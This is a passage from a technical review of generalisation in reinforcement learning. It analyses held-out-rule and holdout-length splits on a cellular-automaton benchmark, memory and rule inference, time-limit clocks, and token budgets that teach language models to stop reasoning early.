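To test this, the researchers blanked out the description in a random half of the training samples. Accuracy on unsupported rules rose from 34.6% to 58.8%, which is above the floor, while accuracy on new combinations fell only from 98.3% to 96.5%. When the descriptions were also hidden during the test, the network trained with blanked-out descriptions solved 52.4% of the puzzles with unsupported rules, compared with 28.0% for the original network. This fits the crutch explanation well, although nobody looked inside the networks to see what they had learned.

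The deficit is fairly robust. It appeared in all six further draws, from two other sets of unsupported rules. In each draw, the network with descriptions scored 9 to 17 points below the floor, while the network with solved examples scored 8 to 15 points above it. Doubling the length of training didn't remove the deficit. But descriptions are shorter than solved examples, and in this design a longer input means a slightly larger network. Padding the descriptions to the same length, as a control, made the deficit worse on one set of rules and removed most of it on the other.

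The description network can also do well on worlds with an unsupported rule. In another of their splits, 20 test worlds contained one, and the network's accuracy on them ranged from 21% to 94%.

The level of novelty also doesn't determine the score. An earlier version of the study reported only 66% accuracy for descriptions at L1. Gangloff and Hůla reran the old and new training code on the old and new splits, both of which tested new combinations of familiar rules. With either version of the code, accuracy was about 66% on the old split and at least 95% on the new one.

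The finding matters for reinforcement learning when the agent receives the context as an input. A Tape agent that received the rule's eight outputs might learn to depend on them in the same way. If it received only an arbitrary label for each rule, it could not learn anything about a held-out rule from that rule's label. Pan's agents receive neither the outputs nor a label. Those that can use recent transitions are more like the network with solved examples.

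### Withholding single transitions

A stricter kind of holdout keeps the rules in training but removes particular transitions. In *From Local Prediction Error to Final Outputs*, Wang, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Transformers to apply four operations to the numbers 0 to 30. One operation doubles the number and takes the remainder after division by 31. The 31 numbers and four operations make 124 state–action pairs, and the researchers withheld 16 of them from training. Every number still appeared in training as an input to at least two operations and as an output.

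These networks route each input through one of several internal modules. Wang and colleagues trained one version so that forcing an input through a particular module would carry out a particular operation. When modules were forced this way, the networks were always right on pairs from training but right only 0.21% of the time on withheld pairs, below the 3.2% expected from guessing randomly among 31 numbers. On ordinary sequences of eight operations, the final answer was always right when every pair had appeared in training and wrong about 98% of the time when the sequence used a withheld pair.

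The researchers also trained networks on all 124 pairs, and those were right on both groups. The withheld pairs were therefore no harder than the others, and the earlier networks failed on them because they were missing from training. The most natural explanation is that those earlier networks memorised a table instead of learning arithmetic, though the experiment can't prove it. The gap between the two groups persisted in a follow-up with 97 and 251 numbers. In Gangloff and Hůla's terms, each withheld pair is unsupported, since training included the number and the operation but never the two together.

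An agent cannot memorise such a table in Tape. A single rule has about 137 billion state–action pairs (32 possible flips on each of 4.3 billion tapes), and training covers a tiny fraction of them. An agent that predicts next tapes well, even under the training rules, must have learned something about the local patterns.

Agents do not always fail on state-action pairs they haven't tried. *Twin* (2026) describes an agent that builds a model of each unknown game while playing it. Its models predicted the next state exactly for 98.9% of the pairs the agent had tried, and for 70.1% of the pairs that combined a state it had visited with an action it had never taken there. On 98 probes from other levels or other games, they were exact 16.3% of the time.

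*Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (Shlomi, Levy and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline for a model that predicts the next state in planning problems written as text. The model ranked 128 candidate states, and the true one was in the top five for 99.7% of held-out transitions from familiar problems, 54.6% of those from new problems in a familiar domain and 6.6% of those from new domains. Chance would give 3.9%. Only the new domains change the transition rules, since problems in one domain share the same actions and differ in their objects, starting states and goals. Almost half of the total decline therefore occurred while the rules were unchanged.

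The first of those figures is also inflated, because the same transition could occur in both training and test, and the wrong candidates came from the whole domain, which made many of them easy to reject. On three of the domains, predicting that nothing would change put the true state in the top five 73.7% of the time. For new problems, the wrong candidates came from the same problem as the true state, so some of the drop to 54.6% may be because they were harder to reject.

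## Whether the agent can work out the rule

An agent can fail on a held-out rule even if it has practised every local transition the rule uses, because it doesn't know which rule applies. To a Tape agent without memory, two episodes under different rules can look identical at some moment but require different actions.

Suppose one step remains and the tape has exactly two 1s, side by side. Rule 232 gives each cell the majority value among itself and its two neighbours. The agent wins by flipping one of the 1s, because the remaining 1 then has a 0 on each side and becomes 0. Rule 36 gives a 1 only for the patterns 101 and 010, so a lone 1 survives but a block of three disappears. The agent therefore has to flip a 0 next to the pair. Both rules can produce this tape mid-episode, and no single flip wins under both.

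A policy without memory must either settle on one flip or choose at random. If the two rules are equally likely, it wins at most half the time, however long it trains. An agent that remembers one earlier step can win every time, because the two rules give opposite outputs for every cell that holds a 1.

The same limit applies to the training rules, so a memoryless agent's ID–OOD gap doesn't measure rule inference. If 70% of the training rules call for removing a 1 in this position and the other 30% call for adding one, the best memoryless policy always removes a 1 and wins 70% of the time. The gap is zero if the held-out rules have the same mix and 40 points if they have the opposite mix, but the agent hasn't inferred the rule in either case.

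### One policy for every environment

In *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Irpan and Song (2019) proposed a condition that rules out such conflicts. They argue that a well-designed benchmark should have a single policy that is optimal in every training, validation and test environment. Supervised learning meets this condition automatically because a picture can't be correctly labelled both "dog" and "cat", so one function can be right about every picture. Reinforcement-learning benchmarks also meet it if their environments differ only in the random seed for the starting state, because the best policy for the original task is also best for each seed.

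Hidden dynamics break the condition. A simulated robot often observes only the positions and velocities of its joints, which at any single moment don't reveal the strength of gravity. A policy that reacts only to the current observation therefore can't choose the best action for both weak and strong gravity. Some policy still has the highest average reward across environments, but it may not be the best in any one of them. Irpan and Song accept that such a policy can be good enough if the aim is robustness, but they object that theories of generalisation usually assume training is heading for the policy the designer wants, which may not be true here.

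Irpan and Song propose giving the policy whatever information it needs to choose the best action. The experimenter can add the hidden parameter to the observation, or let the policy use its history of states and actions. They cite earlier work in which a policy with recurrent memory, trained under randomised dynamics, came to encode the hidden parameters in its internal state.

On Tape, giving the agent the rule's eight outputs would meet the condition exactly. Giving it memory would meet the condition only approximately, because the agent must make its first flip before seeing the rule operate. This makes little difference in most 32-step episodes, but under some rules a bad first flip could do lasting damage.

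### Uncertainty from limited training

Even an agent that can observe the context may need memory. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give the example of a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can look through the windows of each enclosure, which works 95% of the time, or read a hand-drawn map that always shows the right place. The robot can learn to read every map in the training zoos perfectly, so training favours the map. But if it misreads more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows would have been better, even though it was worse in every training zoo.

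The map contains the answer, so in the usual sense the robot observes everything it needs. But because it has trained on a limited number of zoos, it is uncertain how to read new maps. Ghosh and colleagues call the result *implicit partial observability*. They model it using all the environments that fit the training data, weighted by how probable each is. Each test episode takes place in one environment drawn from these, and the agent doesn't know which. If the initial probabilities are right, a policy's expected return in this model equals its expected return in the test.

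Another experiment used pictures of clothing. The agent guesses a picture's label, loses a point for each wrong guess and keeps guessing until it is right. A standard DQN agent learned to name one label per picture and repeated that label every turn when it was wrong. Two variants did better on new pictures. One guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other tried labels from most to least likely. All three did equally well on the training pictures, where the first guess was right.

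A small calculation shows how much memory helps. Suppose an agent assigns probability 0.9 to a picture being a shirt and 0.1 to it being a coat. With memory, it guesses "shirt" and then, if that is wrong, "coat", which takes 1.1 guesses on average. Without memory, an agent that always guesses "shirt" never finishes the 10% of episodes in which the picture is a coat. The best it can do is randomise, with probabilities proportional to the square roots of 0.9 and 0.1. It then guesses "shirt" 75% of the time and "coat" 25% of the time, and needs 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6 guesses on average.

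A Tape agent that received an arbitrary label for each rule could rely on the labels during training and ignore its past transitions, much as Gangloff and Hůla's puzzle networks seem to have relied on the descriptions they were given. It would then reach the held-out rules with no practice at working out a rule from transitions.

### Identifying a rule on Tape

An ideal reasoner would start with a probability for each candidate rule and update it after every step. Pan gives the update for Tape:

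pₜ₊₁(z) ∝ pₜ(z) × 1[sₜ₊₁ = F_z(G(sₜ, aₜ))]

Here pₜ(z) is the probability of rule z before the step, G flips the chosen cell and F_z applies rule z to the whole tape. The bracketed term is 1 if rule z predicts the tape that followed, and 0 otherwise. The sign ∝ means the results are rescaled to add up to 1. Because the rules are deterministic, each step eliminates every rule that made a wrong prediction.

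The eight-cell example from the start of the report shows how this works. The first step displayed four patterns and their outputs: 010, 100 and 001 gave 1, and 000 gave 0. That leaves the outputs for 111, 110, 101 and 011 unknown, so 2⁴ = 16 of the 256 rules are still possible. The tape is now 11000001, and the agent's next flip affects how much it learns:

| Next flip | Tape after the flip | Unknown patterns it contains | Rules left after the step | Expected share of wrong cells |
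|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell 1 | 01000001 | 101 | 8 | 0.563 |
| Cell 4 | 11010001 | 111, 110, 101, 011 | 1 | 0.625 |

Flipping cell 4 adds a 1 to the tape and probably leaves it further from the goal, but it identifies the rule for certain.

Pan built a controller that weighs these two considerations. It scores each flip as 0.25 times the expected information gain in bits, minus the expected share of wrong cells. The expected gain is one bit for cell 1 and four bits for cell 4. Cell 1 therefore scores 0.25 − 0.563 = −0.313 and cell 4 scores 1 − 0.625 = 0.375, so the controller ranks cell 4 above cell 1.

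A full-sized tape usually makes such experiments unnecessary. An exact count gives an 84% chance that one step on a random 32-cell tape reveals the whole rule, compared with only about 37% on a 16-cell tape. As a rough estimate, each cell has a 7/8 chance of not showing a given pattern, so the pattern is absent from the 32-cell tape with probability (7/8)³², or 1.4%, and the chance that at least one of the eight patterns is absent is about 11%. This estimate is too low because neighbouring patterns share cells, and 000 and 111 tend to cluster. Those two are each missing 6.9% of the time, while 010 and 101 are each missing 1.5% of the time and the other four 0.1% each.

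When a single pattern is missing, two candidate rules remain, and the agent can often create the missing pattern with a flip. An ideal reasoner that knows every cell follows the same three-cell rule would therefore nearly always identify the rule within a few of its 32 steps. A neural network has to learn from its training episodes that all cells follow the same three-cell rule.

The list of candidate rules also matters. If it contains only the training rules, it lacks the true rule in a held-out episode, and a strict update would eventually eliminate every candidate. Pan avoids this by leaving a small probability on rules that made wrong predictions, and tests the controller both with the training rules alone and with the full pool. With only the training rules, the controller may settle on a rule that differs from the true one in a single output but can still behave very differently.

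For an agent that can update its beliefs in this way, clearing the tape is harder than identifying the rule. Pan's controller reached the goal in 27.3% of episodes under training rules and 20.2% under held-out rules. It looks only one step ahead, so once it knows the rule, it picks the flip that leaves the fewest wrong cells on the next tape. Under many rules, the agent would have to temporarily increase the number of wrong cells before it could clear the tape.

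### Evidence in the current state

A memoryless agent can sometimes recognise the rule from the current state alone. Under rule 4, for example, a cell becomes 1 only if it was a 1 with a 0 on each side, so two neighbouring cells can't both be 1 after an update. A tape with two adjacent 1s in mid-episode therefore rules out rule 4. In some environments, the current state reveals enough about the rule that an agent gains little from remembering earlier steps.

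Smirnov and colleagues measure what remains to be learned with a quantity they call *predictive headroom*:

headroom = E[ D_KL( T_θ(s′ | s, a) ‖ T̄(s′ | s, a) ) ]

In this formula, θ is the hidden context, such as the wind, and T_θ gives the probability of each next state s′ when the context is known. T̄ is the best prediction without the context. It averages the predictions for all contexts, weighted by how often each occurs among visits to that state and action. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much worse T̄ predicts than T_θ. The expectation E covers the contexts, states and actions in the collected data. Headroom is the average improvement in one-step prediction from learning the context, which equals the information the context adds about the next state once the current state and action are known.

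If a wind always pushes the agent one cell to the left or one cell to the right, and both directions are equally likely at the agent's position, knowing the wind's direction is worth ln 2 = 0.69 nats (a nat is a unit of information, about 1.44 bits). If 90% of visits to that position happen under a left wind, the headroom there falls to 0.33 nats. An agent's position can provide this kind of evidence when it drifts across an open room, because it tends to end up downwind. Headroom is also low at the downwind wall because the wall blocks the push, so the next state is much the same with or without the wind.

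Smirnov and colleagues compute three quantities to separate these two causes. The *fixed* value compares the contexts at a standard set of states and actions, and gives each context its original probability. The *matched* value keeps those probabilities but uses the states and actions that the agent visited. The *visited* value is the headroom, and also accounts for how often each context occurs at each visited state.

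They tested three environments, with 5,000 episodes of random actions in each setting. Wind is a small grid with a random drift along each axis. In Resistance, on the same grid, each action fails with a hidden probability of up to 0.9. Attractor is a point mass that a force pulls toward one of four hidden corners. All values are in nats:

| Environment | Fixed | Matched | Visited (headroom) |
|---|---|---|---|
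| Wind | 0.871 | 0.620 | 0.077 |
| Resistance | 0.062 | 0.059 | 0.055 |
| Attractor | 1.006 | 1.006 | 0.109 |

All three have low headroom, for different reasons. In Resistance, the hidden probability has little effect on the next state anywhere. In Wind and Attractor, the context has a large effect, but the agent's position or velocity already provides most of the evidence about it. Raising the top wind speed wouldn't necessarily make Wind a better test of inference, since a stronger wind is also easier to infer from the agent's position.

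Resetting the state during an episode removes some of those traces. When Smirnov and colleagues moved the Wind agent to a random position every ten steps, without changing the wind, headroom rose from 0.078 to 0.411. Resetting every two steps raised it to 0.723. In Attractor, resetting both position and velocity every ten steps raised headroom from 0.112 to 0.473. Resetting only the position raised it to 0.143, because the velocity still reflected the pull. Resets also change which states the agent visits, so not all of the increase comes from the lost evidence.

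Knowing the rule can help far more at the start of a Tape episode. If all 256 rules are equally likely and the tape is random, knowing the rule removes one bit of uncertainty about the next tape for each different pattern on the current one, or about 7.8 bits (5.4 nats) on the first step. This figure should fall during the episode because later tapes give some evidence about the rule, as the rule 4 example shows.

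These measurements are a limited guide to agents' scores. A trained policy visits different states from a random one, so an experimenter would have to measure headroom again under that policy. Better prediction doesn't always lead to better actions, either. But if headroom is low, a context-inferring agent may barely beat a memoryless one because there is little to infer.

### Tape at half size

Pan ran a smaller version of Tape, with 16 cells and 16 steps, to compare PEARL-DQN, which has its window of recent transitions, with DQN + RAD, which has no memory. A planner that knows the true rule provides a reference. It tries out random sequences of flips in simulation, makes the first flip of the best sequence and then plans again. The table gives strict success in percent:

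| Rules in training | Planner | DQN + RAD | PEARL-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many, with a new draw each episode | 48 | 28 | 35 |
| Only rule 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only rule 4 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Only rule 108 | 100 | 6 | 100 |
| Only rule 204 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Only rule 30 | 10 | 1 | 95 |
| Only rule 110 | 5 | 2 | 94 |

An agent trained and tested on a single rule has no rule to identify. The tape and clock are all that any policy needs, so a network without memory could in principle learn the best one. Pan takes PEARL-DQN's lead in the six rows for the harder single rules as support for the idea that context helps when an agent can identify the rule within an episode, but that lead must have some other cause.

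RAD may be part of the explanation, because it shifts the observed tape but not the action that goes with it. Under rule 204, where the agent wins by flipping 1s, a flip that was correct on the original tape may hit a 0 on the shifted one. Under rule 4, a misaligned flip is more likely to work, since flipping a lone 1 or either of its neighbours removes it, and DQN + RAD always succeeded on that rule. Running plain DQN on the same six rules would help test this explanation.

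When training includes many rules, the agent has a rule to infer, and PEARL-DQN leads plain DQN by 7 points. The lead is probably real, because the 95% confidence intervals from five seeds don't overlap (33–37% for PEARL-DQN and 25–30% for plain DQN). But whatever helped PEARL-DQN on single rules could also have helped it here. On the full-sized tape, the lead almost disappears. PEARL-DQN's strict success is 7.4% on training rules and 4.8% on held-out rules, while plain DQN's is 7.3% and 4.8%.

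A more direct test would fill PEARL-DQN's window with transitions from a different rule. If the agent's success stayed the same, it would not be using the window to identify the rule. Pan also suggests varying the length of the window and the number of training rules.

The planner's results again show that knowing the rule can help very little. The planner had access to rule 30 throughout and won 10% of its episodes, whereas PEARL-DQN won 95% after training on that rule alone.

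### Agents that estimate the dynamics

Robot-control experiments from 2026 give clearer evidence that estimating the dynamics can help. Benad and colleagues built an agent, DMA*-SH, that learns to compress its recent transitions into eight numbers by predicting how the state will change next. A second network turns these numbers into a small set of weights shared by the policy, the value estimate and the prediction model. Reward affects the rest of the policy but not these shared weights. When the researchers let the policy's reward signal change the shared weights too, returns fell to nearly zero in the environments with conflicting contexts.

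Benad and colleagues separate environments where one memoryless policy can do reasonably well in every context from those where it can't, such as the ones with a reversing switch. These are the scores in the second group, on a scale where 1 is the top of each environment's range:

| Agent | How it gets the context | Training contexts | Held-out contexts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | It doesn't | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.07 |
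| Amago | Recurrent memory | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.15 |
| Concat | Receives the true values | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.15 |
| DMA*-SH | Estimates it from recent transitions | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.11 |

The memoryless agent can't infer anything and has by far the lowest scores, but it also has the smallest gap, so ranking these agents by gap would put it first. Memory and inference matter much less in the other group of environments, where a compromise works. There, the memoryless agent scored 0.79 in training and 0.55 on held-out contexts, compared with 0.84 and 0.59 for DMA*-SH.

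DMA*-SH also beat the agent that received the true context, so how a policy uses the information can matter as much as having it. Its eight-number summary held less information about the exact context than the summaries of simpler versions, which got lower returns. In a task with a point mass and a reversible motor, the summaries were distinct for the two motor directions but overlapped for different masses. This makes sense because the mass has little effect on which way the agent should push. An agent may need only the part of the rule that changes its choice of action.

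In the tasks with a reversible motor, the agent had already trained with both directions, and only the masses or lengths in these held-out contexts lay outside the training range. The results show that an agent can recognise a familiar switch under unfamiliar physical conditions, but not that it could work out a kind of switch it had never met.

*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* reports a smaller benefit for a simulated humanoid robot that copies recorded human movements under varying wind and gravity. The researchers added a network that estimates the dynamics from the trajectory so far and passes the estimate to the policy. The best version cut the tracking error from 132.7 to 121.5 under the training dynamics and from 151.6 to 145.9 under out-of-distribution dynamics. Without the estimate, the robot sometimes braced as if against a wind that wasn't blowing,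 and lost its balance while getting up.

Here too, the better agent has the larger gap. The estimate reduced error under both familiar and unfamiliar dynamics, but it helped more under familiar ones, so the gap grew from 18.9 to 24.4.

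## What "longer" means in a holdout-length split

Researchers use "length" to mean at least four things: the time limit, the number of steps a task requires, the size of the state, and the number of operations chained together. Tape's Rule 204, which copies every cell unchanged, gives a simple example of each because the agent needs exactly one step for every 1 on the tape.

| What gets longer | Example under rule 204 | Is it harder for an agent that trained on both lengths? |
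|---|---|---|
| Time limit | The same tapes, with 64 steps allowed instead of 32 | No |
| Steps required | At most eight 1s in training, 16 in the test | Yes, if any step can go wrong |
| State | 32 cells in training, 64 in the test | Yes, if the time limit stays at 32 |
| Chain of operations | Predicting the tape after four updates instead of one | No, but it is under most other rules |

Whether a longer time limit makes a task harder depends on what ends an episode. On Tape, reaching the goal ends the episode, so extra time can only help. If a robot has to stay upright, a fall ends the episode, and surviving 1,000 steps is at least as hard as surviving 200. If reward arrives at every step, the total can grow with the limit even if the agent acts no better, so raw returns from the two lengths aren't comparable.

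### More steps to the goal

In *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025) trained agents to reach nearby goals and tested them on distant ones, keeping the dynamics and observations fixed. They use "horizon" to mean how far away the goal is in time, not the step limit.

Perfect generalisation from nearby goals to distant ones is provably possible. Suppose an agent acts optimally from any starting point when the goal is at most 10 steps away. A goal 20 steps away has a waypoint about halfway along the shortest route. If the agent takes the same action toward the goal as it would toward the waypoint, that action is also optimal. The same argument extends the range to 40 steps, then 80, and so on. A policy matches its actions in this way if it follows a distance estimate that obeys the triangle inequality, d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g), for every start s,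 waypoint w and goal g. Some neural networks guarantee the inequality by construction.

The proof assumes that training covered short trips everywhere in the state space, so the distant goals are familiar places that haven't been paired with those starting points before. Gangloff and Hůla's puzzles similarly combine familiar rules in new ways. Reaching a goal in a part of a maze that the agent never explored during training would be a different test.

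Real agents lose some success with distance. Myers and colleagues summarise the loss with a number η, the share of success that remains each time the distance doubles. If an agent always succeeds within the training distance, then its success rate summed over all distances, in units of the training distance, is at worst

1 + η + 2η² + 4η³ + … = 1 + η/(1 − 2η), for η < 1/2

Each new band of distances is twice as wide as the one before, so the sum grows without limit when η, the fraction of success kept each time the distance doubles, is 1/2 or more. At η = 0.1, the sum is 1.125. In a simple navigation task, several methods had η near 0.5, and the best, which used a network that guarantees the triangle inequality, had about 0.8. After three doublings, an agent with η = 0.8 keeps 51% of its success and one with η = 0.5 keeps 12.5%. In a harder test with a simulated four-legged robot trained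 on goals up to 10 metres away, no method generalised perfectly to longer distances.

These comparisons between methods are fair because all the methods trained on nearby goals and faced the same distant ones. But η doesn't measure how much of the drop in performance comes from training only on nearby goals. Distant goals would probably be harder even for an agent that had practised them, since Myers and colleagues' robot has more chances to stumble on the way. Training a second agent on the distant goals would separate the effect of training from the effect of distance.

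### A bigger tape or a deeper chain

The January 2026 version of Tape let a holdout-length test change the tape length as well as the horizon. Going from 32 cells to 64 raises the number of inputs from 33 to 65 and the number of actions from 32 to 64. An ordinary fully connected network trained on 32 cells can't read the longer tape and has no output for flipping cell 40. The designer would need another kind of network, such as one that applies the same weights at every cell, and the test would then partly measure that choice. Because the interface changes with the tape length, this split doesn't isolate length the way a holdout-rule split isolates the rule.

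A longer tape can also require more steps. A random 64-cell tape has 32 ones on average, and under rule 204 about 45% of such tapes need more than 32 steps. Raising H along with L avoids this but changes two variables at once.

Pan's half-sized experiments suggest how much scale matters. Going from 16 cells and 16 steps to 32 of each cuts the true-rule planner's success from 48% to 18.7%, and PEARL-DQN's success on training rules from 35% to 7.4%. PEARL-DQN trained separately at each size, so its drop reflects difficulty and training budget, not transfer between sizes. The budget matters because a 16-cell tape has only 65,536 states, and 200,000 training steps could visit each about three times.

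An experimenter can increase the depth of a computation without enlarging the state by asking for a prediction further ahead. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026) does this with rule 110, asking a network for the tape after t updates while keeping the sequence length fixed. No efficient general shortcut is known for rule 110, so more updates should need more sequential computation.

*Beyond Memorization* varies how many steps ahead a network must predict and tests it on held-out rules. The network receives ten successive states of a 20-cell automaton and predicts a later one. Each cell's next value depends on five cells in the current state, so after k updates it depends on 4k + 1 of the original cells, which is 5 for one update and 17 for four. A four-layer Transformer predicted the state exactly 95% of the time one step ahead, 40% at two steps, and less than 25% at three or four.

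Each depth had its own separately trained model, so the four-step model had practised four-step predictions throughout training. Its low score shows that the task was hard for that network and training method, not that the model failed to generalise to longer chains. A holdout-length split would train on one or two steps and test on three or four.

The difficulty also depends on whether the network can generate intermediate steps. When reinforcement learning rewarded only the final prediction but let the model generate intermediate tokens, the model succeeded at three steps. When trained on correct intermediate steps, it was right more than 90% of the time at all four depths. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in fitting several updates into one pass through a small network.

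### Tape with twice the time

Pan's published length test, from H = 32 to H = 64, changes only the time limit. Since success ends an episode, a policy that ignores the clock can't have a lower expected success rate in the longer test. Its first 32 steps are the same, so it still succeeds in every episode where it would have succeeded by then, and it has another 32 steps to succeed in some of the rest. This is also true of an agent with memory, such as PEARL-DQN, as long as the clock doesn't affect its choices.

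The agents nevertheless scored lower. Their success fell by about 4–6% of its original value on the training rules and 14–15% on the held-out rules. For plain DQN, that means roughly the following:

| | H = 32 | H = 64 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training rules | 7.3% | 6.9–7.0% | 0.3–0.4 |
| Held-out rules | 4.8% | 4.1% | 0.7 |

Pan describes the fall as 10–20%, which fits the held-out rules but is two or three times too high for the training rules. Pan also writes that world models degrade most, but DreamerV3, the only world-model agent in the comparison, has the smallest relative fall on held-out rules. The results don't show that any agent copes better with length than the others, because the agents' relative falls differ by only about one percentage point. DreamerV3 starts from a score of about 3.6%, so rounding that score to the nearest tenth of a point can change its relative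 fall by more than this difference.

The falls are unlikely to be due to chance. At H = 32, Pan's 95% intervals extend about 0.1 points either side of the score on training rules and 0.2 on held-out rules. If the H = 64 scores are as precise, a fall of 0.7 points is much larger than the uncertainty, and every agent's score fell. Unless something else differed between the tests, the clock must have caused the falls.

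The clock input is t/H, so doubling H from 32 to 64 makes it run at half speed. At step 16 it reads 0.5 in training and 0.25 in the test. A reading of 0.75 means 8 steps are left in training but 16 in the test, so the agent acts as if it had half the time it has. If the clock had kept dividing by 32, the first 32 steps would have been unchanged and success couldn't have fallen.

A tester could check this with a simple experiment that reuses the starting tapes, runs the clock at its training speed and holds it at 1 after step 32. Expected success would be at least as high as in the original H = 32 test. The difference between this score and the published H = 64 score would be the drop in success caused by the slower clock. That drop is probably larger than the published one, because the additional 32 steps should have produced some extra wins.

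The same reasoning lets us determine how much of a gap is transfer loss, the part that arises because the agent didn't train on the test conditions. Here the longer test can't be harder for an equally prepared agent, so difficulty can't explain any of the fall in performance. Transfer loss is much harder to determine for held-out rules.

Pan divides each agent's success rate by the planner's, which puts plain DQN at 26% of the planner on held-out rules at H = 32. The planner may also win more often with 64 steps, so Pan notes that it has to be rerun at that horizon. Dividing by its 18.7% success rate from H = 32 could hide part of the loss.

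### Why agents have clocks

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) explains why an agent needs to know how much time is left in many tasks. If an episode always stops after T steps, the time left affects what happens next, so it belongs in the state.

The smallest example has two states. The agent starts in A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to B for a reward of 1. It can never leave B, and every further step there gives a reward of −1. The best plan is to stay in A until the last step and then jump. An agent that doesn't observe the time remaining can't tell which step is the last, so the best it can do is always stay in A and earn nothing.

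Another example has a car in a queue, nine places from the exit. At each step, staying in the queue has a 50% chance of moving the car forward one place. Overtaking has an 80% chance of doing so but a 10% chance of causing a crash. With unlimited time, staying in the queue always reaches the exit, while constant overtaking succeeds only (0.8/0.9)⁹ ≈ 35% of the time. With nine steps left, constant overtaking succeeds 13% of the time and staying in the queue 0.2%. The time-aware agent learned to switch between the two according to the time left and its distance from the exit.

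Pardo and colleagues point out that an agent can work out the remaining time from the elapsed time only if the time limit never changes. In a holdout-length split, the limit does change. Tape's clock gives the fraction of time used, so the agent can't calculate the number of steps left unless it also knows H. Giving the agent the number of steps left, H − t, would be correct at any horizon, but in the first half of a 64-step test that number would be higher than any it saw in training.

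Tape may not need a clock for strict success. Once an agent knows the rule, taking the shortest route to the goal wins whenever winning is possible, however much time is left. The clock could still matter while the rule is unknown, or when the goal is out of reach and the agent can only reduce the number of wrong cells.

For tasks with no natural end, Pardo and colleagues recommend a different design. Many algorithms estimate the value of a state by *bootstrapping*, which means adding the reward just received to the estimated value of the next state. At a true ending there is no next value to add. Programs often treat a time limit the same way, which teaches the agent that nothing good can follow the states where training happened to stop. The correction is to use this target for the value estimate:

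y = r, if the task itself ended the episode
y = r + γv(s′), otherwise, including when time ran out

Here γ is the discount factor and v(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. With this change and no clock, a one-legged robot trained in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps. In another task, agents pushed a cube to a series of targets. They trained in 50-step episodes, usually long enough to reach one target, and the test lasted 1,000 steps. The corrected agent reached far more targets than the standard one.

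The same robot learned the opposite habit when it had a clock and a limit of 300 steps. It threw itself forward just before time ran out. This was the right policy for 300 steps because it gained some distance, but the robot would have fallen if the episode had continued. A poor score in a longer test may therefore mean that the agent learned its training task well, but that the task was wrong for the purpose.

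### Rule and length together

Pan's four combinations of rules and horizon give more information than separate tests of each. Separate tests would give only three scores for plain DQN: 7.3% on training rules at H = 32, about 6.9% on training rules at H = 64, and 4.8% on held-out rules at H = 32. If the longer horizon cut success by the same proportion under any rules, DQN would score about 4.6% on held-out rules at H = 64, but it actually scores about 4.1%.

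The longer test therefore lowers performance more under held-out rules, both in points and in proportion, and the gap between training and held-out rules widens from 2.5 points at H = 32 to between 2.8 and 2.9 at H = 64. Perhaps the clock matters less on training rules because more of the wins there come from rules that are easy regardless of the clock's value. Success rates for individual rules at both horizons would help test this.

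A test that changed the rule and the length at once would show a single fall of 3.2 points, from 7.3% to 4.1%. How that fall divides between them depends on which is changed first. If the rule is changed first, it accounts for 2.5 points and the length for 0.7. If the length is changed first, it accounts for 0.3–0.4 points and the rule for 2.8–2.9. With all four scores, the tester can report both divisions.

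### Short budgets that teach early stopping

An agent can also fail a longer test by leaving the extra time unused. Its score doesn't drop, so its gap is zero, even though a better-prepared agent would have improved. Language models are prone to this because the policy partly determines how long an episode lasts. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains, an episode usually ends when the model produces an end marker.

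*Reasoning Cache* (Wu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a training budget can teach a model to stop. The model writes out its reasoning and gets a reward only if it reaches a correct answer within a fixed budget of tokens (words or pieces of words). Longer attempts get no reward, even if they were on their way to the right answer, so training favours finishing within the budget. If the model continues past the budget in a test, it has to work from longer text than any it saw in training, and it often becomes repetitive.

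Wu and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which can process 262,144 tokens. On problems from HMMT, a mathematics competition, 99.17% of the model's reasoning traces ended within about 16,000 tokens, so raising the limit beyond that would hardly change its score. This doesn't prove that a training budget caused the traces to end there, because the model's actual budget isn't public and Wu and colleagues estimated it from where the traces end.

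They got round the habit by changing how the model uses its time. In their method, RC, the model reasons for up to 16,000 tokens, writes a summary of at most 2,048, discards the reasoning and starts again from the problem and the summary. Each round is about as long as the traces it already produces, but the total can be as long as the tester likes. Wu and colleagues also trained a version of the model to reason from such summaries, running three rounds at a time. These are accuracies in percent, with 12 rounds for HMMT and 16 for IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems, in the last three rows:

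| Model and method | Total token budget | HMMT | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, one trace | 16,000 | 39.8 | 40.9 |
| Standard reinforcement learning, one trace | 32,000 | 48.3 | 42.1 |
| Original, revising its full previous answer | 192,000 / 256,000 | 50.0 | 45.8 |
| Original, with RC | 192,000 / 256,000 | 56.7 | 46.3 |
| Trained for RC, with RC | 192,000 / 256,000 | 66.3 | 58.0 |

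With 512,000 tokens, the trained model reached nearly 70% on HMMT. The original model improved without any new training, so it could solve some problems that it had missed when it stopped after one trace. At the same token budget, using summaries instead of full answers raised the score by 6.7 points on HMMT but only half a point on IMO-AnswerBench. HMMT has 30 problems, so a model that reliably solves one more gains 3.3 points.

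Short outputs aren't always a fault. In *DLER*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025) cut answer lengths by more than 70% by training with a simple cutoff, and the answers were still more accurate than those from earlier shortening methods. Short limits also save computing. According to *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), the DeepScaleR project raised its limit from 8,000 tokens to 16,000 and then 24,000, and used about 3,800 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 70,000 for training at full length throughout.

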